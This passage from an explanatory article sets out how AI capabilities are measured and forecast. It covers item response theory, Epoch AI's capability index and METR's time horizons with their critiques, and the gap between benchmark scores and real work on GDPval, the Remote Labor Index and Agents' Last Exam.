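on a benchmark with difficulty $d$ and slope $a$. With a slope of 1, a model of ability 2 scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. With a slope of 3, the same model would score 95% and 5%. A steep benchmark separates models close to its own difficulty very clearly, but it saturates soon afterwards.

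The curve also shows how saturation hides progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose ability rises from one unit below the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it gains 46 percentage points. Two more units of ability add 22 points, and the next two add only 4.

On a multiple-choice test, even the weakest model gets some answers right by guessing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses a version of the formula that allows for this:

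$$\text{score}=c+(1-c)\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-d)\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the score from random guessing. With four options, $c$ is 25%, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 62.5%. The formula describes a single question, and it holds exactly for a benchmark's average only if all the questions are equally difficult. If their difficulty varies, the average rises more gradually with ability, and the fitted slope will be lower.

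### Linking tests through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in late 2025. A program searches for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones. This links models that never took the same test. As an invented example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

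| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model X gets half the questions on the easy benchmark right, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0 on this scale. Model Y scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its ability two units higher, at 2. Y scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 3. Model Z scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which gives it an ability of 4.

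X and Z can be compared only through Y. If Y had memorised some of the easy questions and would otherwise have scored 73%, its ability would be 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty would be 2, and Z's ability would be 3. Contamination in Y would therefore have inflated Z's rating. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so one bad score matters less. But no set of abilities and difficulties matches every score exactly, so the program finds the set that fits best.

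Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Some scores come from developers, who may have published only flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It warns that developers can still tune models to particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively. Because the program fits all the results together, a model's index can change when new results for other models are added.

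The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the gaps unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes would also leave every predicted score the same. Epoch AI therefore chose two reference models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

$$\text{ECI}=130+20\,\frac{\theta-\theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}{\theta_{\text{GPT-5}}-\theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

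A model halfway between them gets 140. A value of 140 means nothing by itself, and there is no maximum.

### What one number leaves out

One number can summarise many benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of that variation. All its weights were positive, and most of the larger ones were similar in size, so it was close to an ordinary average.

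Half of the variation in scores is a lot for one number to explain. Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those it found in random data of the same shape. Only one looked larger than chance would produce, and only slightly. This component gave positive weight to benchmarks on which agents operate computers or do office work, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in missing scores by copying them from similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than it is.

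A profile keeps such differences visible. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method in which a language model uses written rubrics to rate each test item on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and how unusual the item is. Each AI model then gets a separate ability score for each demand, based on how its success rate falls as that demand rises.

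Suppose two models have the same average ability, but one is strong in reasoning and weak in chemistry while the other is the reverse. A single index would predict the same result for both on a logic puzzle, whereas a profile would favour the first. ADeLe can also predict results on an item that no model has tried, because its ratings come from the item's content, while item response theory needs some answers to an item before it can estimate the difficulty. In tests with 15 language models, the 18 ratings gave better predictions than two methods that used the items' text directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of training.

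However, the ratings are useful only if they capture what makes an item hard for a model. People's judgments of difficulty can be a poor guide to that, as with the writers' labels on GPQA-Diamond.

### A test of several capabilities

The structured capabilities model, published in February 2026 in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, infers several capabilities from the scores themselves. It assumes that larger models tend to be more capable, but that models of the same size can differ. Capability $k$ of model $j$, which has $n_j$ parameters, is

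$$c_{kj}=w_k\log n_j+\epsilon_{kj}$$

The weight $w_k$ gives the effect of size, and $\epsilon_{kj}$ is the part that size doesn't explain. Each benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of these capabilities plus an error specific to that benchmark, which can account for quirks such as an awkward answer format. Before fitting the model, the analysis undoes the S-curve, so that an increase from 95% to 98% counts for more than one from 50% to 53%.

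The thesis compares this method with two others, using results for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Factor analysis, the standard method in psychology, also infers hidden capabilities but does not account for model size. Observational scaling laws compress the scores into principal components and use them to predict other scores, but the components do not account for errors specific to one benchmark.

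Factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. The structured model found three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis argues that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for model size. But factor analysis without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) after the scores were transformed to undo the S-curve. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with the inclusion of model size making little difference. So the number of capabilities an analyst finds can depend on how they prepare the scores.

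In another test, the thesis left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict scores on the missing one. It fitted the predictions to the lowest 80% of scores and tested them on the highest 20%, much as a forecaster has to predict the performance of strong models from that of weaker ones.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
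| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that used benchmark results did much better than size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but one subtask, on ordering events in time, accounts for about 70% of the difference between their averages. The thesis reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), but its test treats the two methods' errors as unrelated, although they come from the same subtasks. Pairing the errors by subtask lowers the p-value to about 0.18, which is still weak evidence of a difference. The structured model may be easier to interpret, but the experiment doesn't establish that it predicts better.

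### Cause or summary

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test. In both cases, the latent ability might be something inside the model or person that produces the scores, or it might only be a convenient summary of them.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

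Among pupils aged 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and arithmetic scores all rise together, and one component would capture much of the variation. This is because older children have had longer to grow and learn, not because a single ability causes all three. Similarly, newer language models have usually had more training of many kinds.

Changing one ability and measuring the others would provide better evidence of whether a single ability causes the scores. If it does, training a model to write code should also raise its mathematics and reading scores by the amounts that the fitted curves predict. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence against a single cause, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents had not produced exceptional results in advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which they would need less if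 improving one ability improved all the others. However, specialised data might also improve other abilities.

For now, it is safer to treat a general index as a summary of benchmark scores. A summary is enough to rank models or estimate a missing score, as long as developers keep improving many abilities together. But if a developer trained a model almost entirely on coding, the model's index would probably overstate its other abilities.

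### Difficulty in human time

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but replaces the estimated difficulty with the time a task takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR times work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person, and uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times.

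The agent then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the task gets longer:

$$p(t)=\sigma\bigl(b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ is the slope per doubling of task length. At $t=h$, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the part inside $\sigma$ has to equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task has to be shorter by a factor of $2^{2.31}$, or about 5, which puts the 80% horizon at 1.6 hours. With a slope of 1.2, it would be 3.6 hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability.

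The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

A time horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an 8-hour task in an hour or two. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success rates on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the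 rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An engineer who knows the code might need much less time for the same task, so a horizon of 8 hours doesn't mean an agent can do a day of that engineer's work.

### From one hour to 27

METR's original dataset showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by ten in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks, so they are a rougher guide than a fitted trend.

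METR needed the new tasks because a scale in human time can saturate too. The scale has no upper limit, but measuring a long horizon requires tasks long enough that the model often fails them. METR's previous set had 228 tasks, none longer than about 30 hours, and METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the effect on the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

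The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers, but the update also included work that software can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on such work, and that on coding and optimisation tasks the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

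### Which tasks, and whose time

The time horizon has become very influential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Critics have focused on how few tasks some of the estimates are based on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

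A METR researcher replied to a related criticism in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. He said METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive. That is a fair defence of using the tasks to measure the long-run trend, but not small differences between models. METR itself says in its note on limitations that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

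The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the dataset in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 had estimated times. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the longest tasks in such data are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

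METR's figures for timed tasks also leave out people who tried and failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with these attempts included. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so including failures raises the estimated task lengths and the horizons.

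| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Use only private tasks | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others | METR |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | METR |
| Correct for noisy human times | Down roughly 25–40% for Claude Opus 4.6, but very uncertain | METR |
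| Count failed human attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

The fall on private tasks came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The choice of curve can also cause a model's horizon to fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the original curve unusually flat, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

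The trend is much more robust than any single horizon. If every task took people 40% longer than METR recorded, correcting the times would raise every horizon by 40% but leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated doubling time more. Suppose METR had given its longest tasks to its best engineers, so that a task recorded as 16 hours would take a typical engineer 32. A recorded rise from 1 hour to 16 would then really be a rise from 1 hour to 32, which is five doublings instead of four. If the rise took 16 months, the doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of 4. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

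Human time also predicts difficulty much better for some kinds of work than for others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR later said the results showed similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceived screens poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. A time horizon is therefore specific to a set of tasks.

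### How much better is one model than another?

All these scales can rank models, but Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that they can't show how much better one model is than another. He compares capability with temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. He argues that no measure of AI capability has such a unit, so questions about how fast AI is improving have no clear answer. On a benchmark of scientific breakthroughs, for example, the step from 0% to 1% could matter far more than any later step of the same size.

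Raw percentages are clearly open to this objection. Epoch AI says that its index avoids it, because a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But this depends on the form of the equation. Replace each ability $\theta$ with $A=e^{\theta}$ and each difficulty $d$ with $D=e^{d}$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{A^{a}}{A^{a}+D^{a}}$$

Every predicted score is the same, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one version over the other. Yet the three models in the earlier example, which had abilities of 0, 2 and 4, now have abilities of 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The two steps between them were equal on the first scale, but on the new one the second step is more than seven times as large as the first. Lewis is right that we can't tell from scores alone which description of the progress is correct.

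On any given benchmark, equal steps in ability still multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by equal factors. If the benchmark has a slope of 1, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whether the score rises from 50% to 73% or from 73% to 88%. Readers can therefore use the scale to compare the sizes of two improvements in the odds of success on these benchmarks, but not to measure how much more capable a model has become in general.

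Hours are a more familiar unit, and 8 hours is twice 4. But each doubling of human time doesn't necessarily add the same amount of difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating how hard each task was for the models and comparing this with its human time. Difficulty generally rose with time, but tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that took 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

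Nguyen and Fithian's corrected curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's straight-line assumption did, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore work better as a general ability score for software tasks than as literal task lengths. They say the relationship could change again for tasks longer than a day, where there is little data.

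Because capability has no natural unit, a gradual speed-up on one scale can be a straight line on another. For example, a steady doubling of horizons becomes a steady rise in their logarithm. An abrupt change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because it will still show up after any smooth change of scale. But a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found could make the pace appear to change abruptly when it hasn't, since horizons would rise quickly while models crossed it.

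Epoch AI looked for such changes and found an acceleration on three metrics. Finding it on all three makes it less likely to be an artifact of how one scale was built. But all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where software can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

Converting one scale into another adds uncertainty. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, and forecasters have used such relationships to estimate horizons that METR never measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared some of these estimates with companies' data on their own research tasks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in the conversion may explain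 part of the gap, but the companies' tasks are also messier than METR's, and the ratios don't show how much each factor contributes.

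## Predicting performance on real work

Forecasters estimated far longer time horizons than OpenAI and Google found on their own research tasks. Predicting how well a model will do real work is similarly difficult, because the work can differ from the test in several ways. A tester can estimate most of these differences separately, which usually gives a better forecast than the test score alone.

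### Four parts of the gap

Suppose a model scores 85% on a benchmark of insurance claims, and an insurer wants to know how it would handle the company's own claims. These may include more unusual cases than the benchmark does. The insurer's supervisors may reject answers that the benchmark's grader accepts. The model may also have to work with vaguer instructions and clumsier software. If the insurer changed one of these things at a time, it might get results like these (the numbers are invented):

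| Setting | Success rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's items, grader and test conditions | 85% | |
| With the insurer's mix of claims | 65% | 20 points |
| And with the supervisors' standard | 50% | 15 points |
| And with the insurer's instructions and software | 45% | 5 points |

The drops add up to the full gap of 40 points, although the size of each can depend on the order in which the conditions are changed. It is useful to separate the drops because they have different remedies. For example, the insurer could send unusual claims to people or write clearer instructions. Real conditions can also raise the success rate, for example when an employee answers the model's questions. METR measured one of these drops for code when it compared automatic scores with maintainers' judgments.

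The last part of the gap is work that no benchmark item contains, such as calming an angry claimant on the phone, so the 45% doesn't cover it. This part can be very large. In Mercor's map, only about 5% of the official tasks in American jobs have benchmark items.

### Reweighting the score

Suppose the model in the example gets 90% of common claims right and 40% of unusual ones. The benchmark has nine common claims for every unusual one, so the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. If the insurer receives the two kinds in equal numbers, the expected success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%, which is 20 points lower.

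A system's deployment distribution is the set of inputs it receives in use and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between this distribution and that of the test inputs. When only the frequencies differ, the tester can correct the score by weighting each type of input by its frequency in the job instead of its weight in the benchmark.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the benchmark has 100 items, only ten are unusual claims, yet they now determine half of the estimate. The margin of error grows from about 6 points to about 16. Testing the model on another 100 unusual claims would reduce the margin to between 5 and 6 points.

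Reweighting fails if nobody knows how often each kind of input occurs in the job. An insurer launching a new product might know only that between 20% and 60% of claims will be unusual, so the forecast could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Reweighting also fails for kinds of input that the benchmark never tested. If a fifth of the claims concern flood damage and no benchmark item does, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 52% to 72%, even if the model gets exactly 65% of the other claims right.

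Another, less obvious assumption is that the job's unusual claims are as hard for the model as the benchmark's. This can fail even when a new test closely copies the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. Models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones, so the researchers concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images, not from years of reusing the old test set.

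In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to the replication itself. Recht's team had used workers' ratings to match the new images to the old ones, but the ratings were noisy, so the match was worse than it looked. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This shows how hard it is to establish that two sets of inputs are equally difficult, even when both contain ordinary photographs.

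### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can also behave differently on inputs that the test leaves out. Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google, and 39 colleagues studied this in 2020 and called it underspecification. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes how the team trained several copies of a model on the same data, usually changing only the parameters' random starting values. They checked that the copies had nearly the same test score, then gave each copy a stress test, which measured something important that the ordinary test did not.

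The copies varied much more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, sometimes ten times as much. Image classifiers differed in how accurately they classified pixelated pictures, medical imaging systems in how much the type of camera affected them, and language models in how they responded to the gender of a pronoun. A hospital with an unusual camera therefore couldn't rely on a good score on the ordinary test, or even on another hospital's success with a different copy of the same system.

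In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described the problem that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he suggested averaging them. D'Amour finds this helpful but incomplete, because when copies of a model vary a lot on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best of them. He would rather developers state what they require of a model beyond accuracy and test for it directly.

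Each model in the 2020 study did one task, and most users of today's language models never see several copies of the same model. But they do have to choose between models with similar scores, and those scores may not show which model will handle their work better.

### Benchmarks made from samples of work

A more direct way to narrow the gap is to build the test from work people have actually done. Three recent benchmarks do this.

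OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. It draws these from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, selecting the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a human expert. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. To grade a model on the 220 published tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare its product with the human one without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

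The blinding wasn't perfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Human graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and video games. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that people compare each AI product with one made by a paid professional, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

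*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, replaces most human grading with software. Its 1,490 tasks span 55 fields, though some tasks were still awaiting final checks. They are based on projects that experts had already completed and then submitted, many of which had taken days or weeks. Many tasks give no credit unless the agent meets a certain condition. For instance, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, and is otherwise graded on the accuracy of the part. An agent passes a task only if it gets full credit.

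| Benchmark | Who set the tasks | What counts as success | Best first result | Latest 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Experts rate the product as good as or better than a human's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers, from real projects | People judge the product at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) |
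| Agents' Last Exam | Experts, from completed projects | Full credit, mostly from software checks | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The improvement on Agents' Last Exam is smaller than it looks, because the tasks changed. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on an earlier set of 147 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists them at 43.4% and 42.6% on the current 122 tasks. The new set seems to be easier or to contain fewer faulty tasks. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, does not publish a GPT-5.5 result on the new set to compare directly with the original 24.0%.

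### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85%, 24% and 6%

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5.5*), 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam, and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The parts of the gap help explain why these scores differ so much.

One reason is that the benchmarks define success differently. GDPval's percentage is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so two equally good experts who tied in 20% of comparisons would each score 60%. GPT-5.5's 84.9% means that experts usually liked its work at least as much as a person's, but it isn't the share of tasks that met a fixed requirement. On Agents' Last Exam, one failed check is enough to prevent a pass. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the available credit but passed only 38.1% of the tasks.

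The standard explains less of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since both compare the model's work with a professional's. But the kinds of work are very different: GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the index includes much more design, 3D modelling, audio and video. The index's projects are also longer, averaging about 25 hours. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their results fell steadily as tasks got longer.

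Agents' Last Exam also includes a lot of specialised software. Graphical programs are the main tool for 34% of its public tasks, but agents often tried to do these tasks by writing scripts instead. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in one harness, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

Test conditions also affect scores. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, whereas employees often have to work out what a request means. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse. The choice of harness can have a larger effect. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw. But that is an extreme case. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model generally mattered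 about three times as much as the choice among well-built harnesses.

These comparisons don't show how many points each cause contributes. Researchers could measure this by changing one cause at a time, for example by having GDPval's graders judge the products from Agents' Last Exam.

All three benchmarks also leave out a lot of work. GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work, but only digital work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and one other benchmark. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

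### From a win rate to hours saved

Even an accurate success rate is not a measure of how much work a model saves, because someone has to check its output. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough:

$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the time to review its product, $H$ the time a person needs for the task, and $w$ the chance that the product is good enough. On the published tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it worked roughly 90 times as fast as a person. But its win rate in this analysis, $w$, was 39%, so the expected time with the model is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working without it.

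With these times, the model saves time only if its success rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. GPT-5.5, at 84.9% (a figure that also counts ties), would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, unless review became quicker.

The estimate is too pessimistic in some ways, since a person can often fix a bad product without starting again, and human work needs review too. But it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, and a company could lose more from one of these than it saved on all the other tasks. Other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a person and rated about 3% of its products catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

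### Do scores carry over to other tasks?

There is a reasonable case that general scores predict results on new tasks. Newer models have improved on all three work benchmarks, and earlier studies could predict results on a held-out test from results on others, as ADeLe does with its ratings of what each item demands. The published results also allow a small check. OpenAI's announcement gives GDPval scores for four models that Sun and colleagues ran in OpenClaw:

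| Model | GDPval | Agents' Last Exam (OpenClaw) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 14.1% |

The order is the same on both tests, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But the agreement is fragile. In another harness, ALE-Claw, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 18.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed only 11.8%.

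General scores are less useful for choosing between closely matched models. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 22.0%, each in its developer's own harness. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored 16.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Someone who used the first test to choose between them for freelance projects would have picked the worse model. The leading model also varies by field. On Snorkel AI's own benchmarks, Gemini 4 Argon came first on legal work but third on manufacturing decisions, well behind Meta's Muse Wonder.

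Success rates carry over even less well than rankings. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. It passed 23.3% of 105 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Agents can also attempt these by typing commands, but the tasks are longer professional projects.

### Matching cognitive profiles to jobs

A profile of several abilities might predict results on particular tasks better than a single score. In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues published a method for this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare a profile to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is more useful for predicting her next jump than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts at unknown heights. They also argue that a weaker system that fails predictably can be easier to use than a stronger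 one that fails unpredictably.

Their method extends the approach behind ADeLe:

1. Two language models rated nearly 20,000 items from existing benchmarks by how much each demands of 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups.
2. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistical model estimated how capable each of six AI systems was in each group.
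3. In a questionnaire, 410 employees picked the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most.
4. The researchers combined the two sets of results into a suitability score.

In the main analysis, the logarithm of the suitability score $S$ is a weighted average:

$$\log S=\sum_k w_k\,c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the system's estimated capability on a logarithmic scale and $w_k$ is that capability's weight, based on employees' answers. On planning actions, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimate of 4.25 and the next-best system 2.37. If planning actions made up 20% of an activity's weight, the difference would add about 0.38 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over that system.

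Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second, mainly because employees gave most of the weight to the same few capabilities whatever the activity. The profiles therefore led to the same choice of best system among the six as a single general ranking would have. This gives some support to general scores, but the six systems included small and older models such as GPT-4o mini, and large overall differences can hide differences between profiles. Comparing closely matched systems, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, would better test whether profiles add anything.

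The study also didn't check its suitability scores against results on real jobs. It tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities, and the estimated suitability rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it shows only that the method works if those assumptions are right.

A suitability score isn't a probability of success either, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Language is essential for answering routine emails, for example, but simple language may be enough. The benchmark items were also mostly text and tested the models without the tools they would normally have at work. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which tasks to try in a pilot. If an organisation recorded its predictions before the pilot and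 compared them with the results, it would also find out whether the profiles predict better than a general score.

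## Measuring performance in actual use

A pilot measures what people achieve with a model, whereas most benchmarks measure what the model does alone. In actual use, people decide which problems to give the model and how to describe them. They also interpret the answers, spend time checking them and deal with the consequences of any mistakes they miss. A model that is right 90% of the time can still do harm if users can't tell which 10% of its answers are wrong.

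### Trials, records and logs

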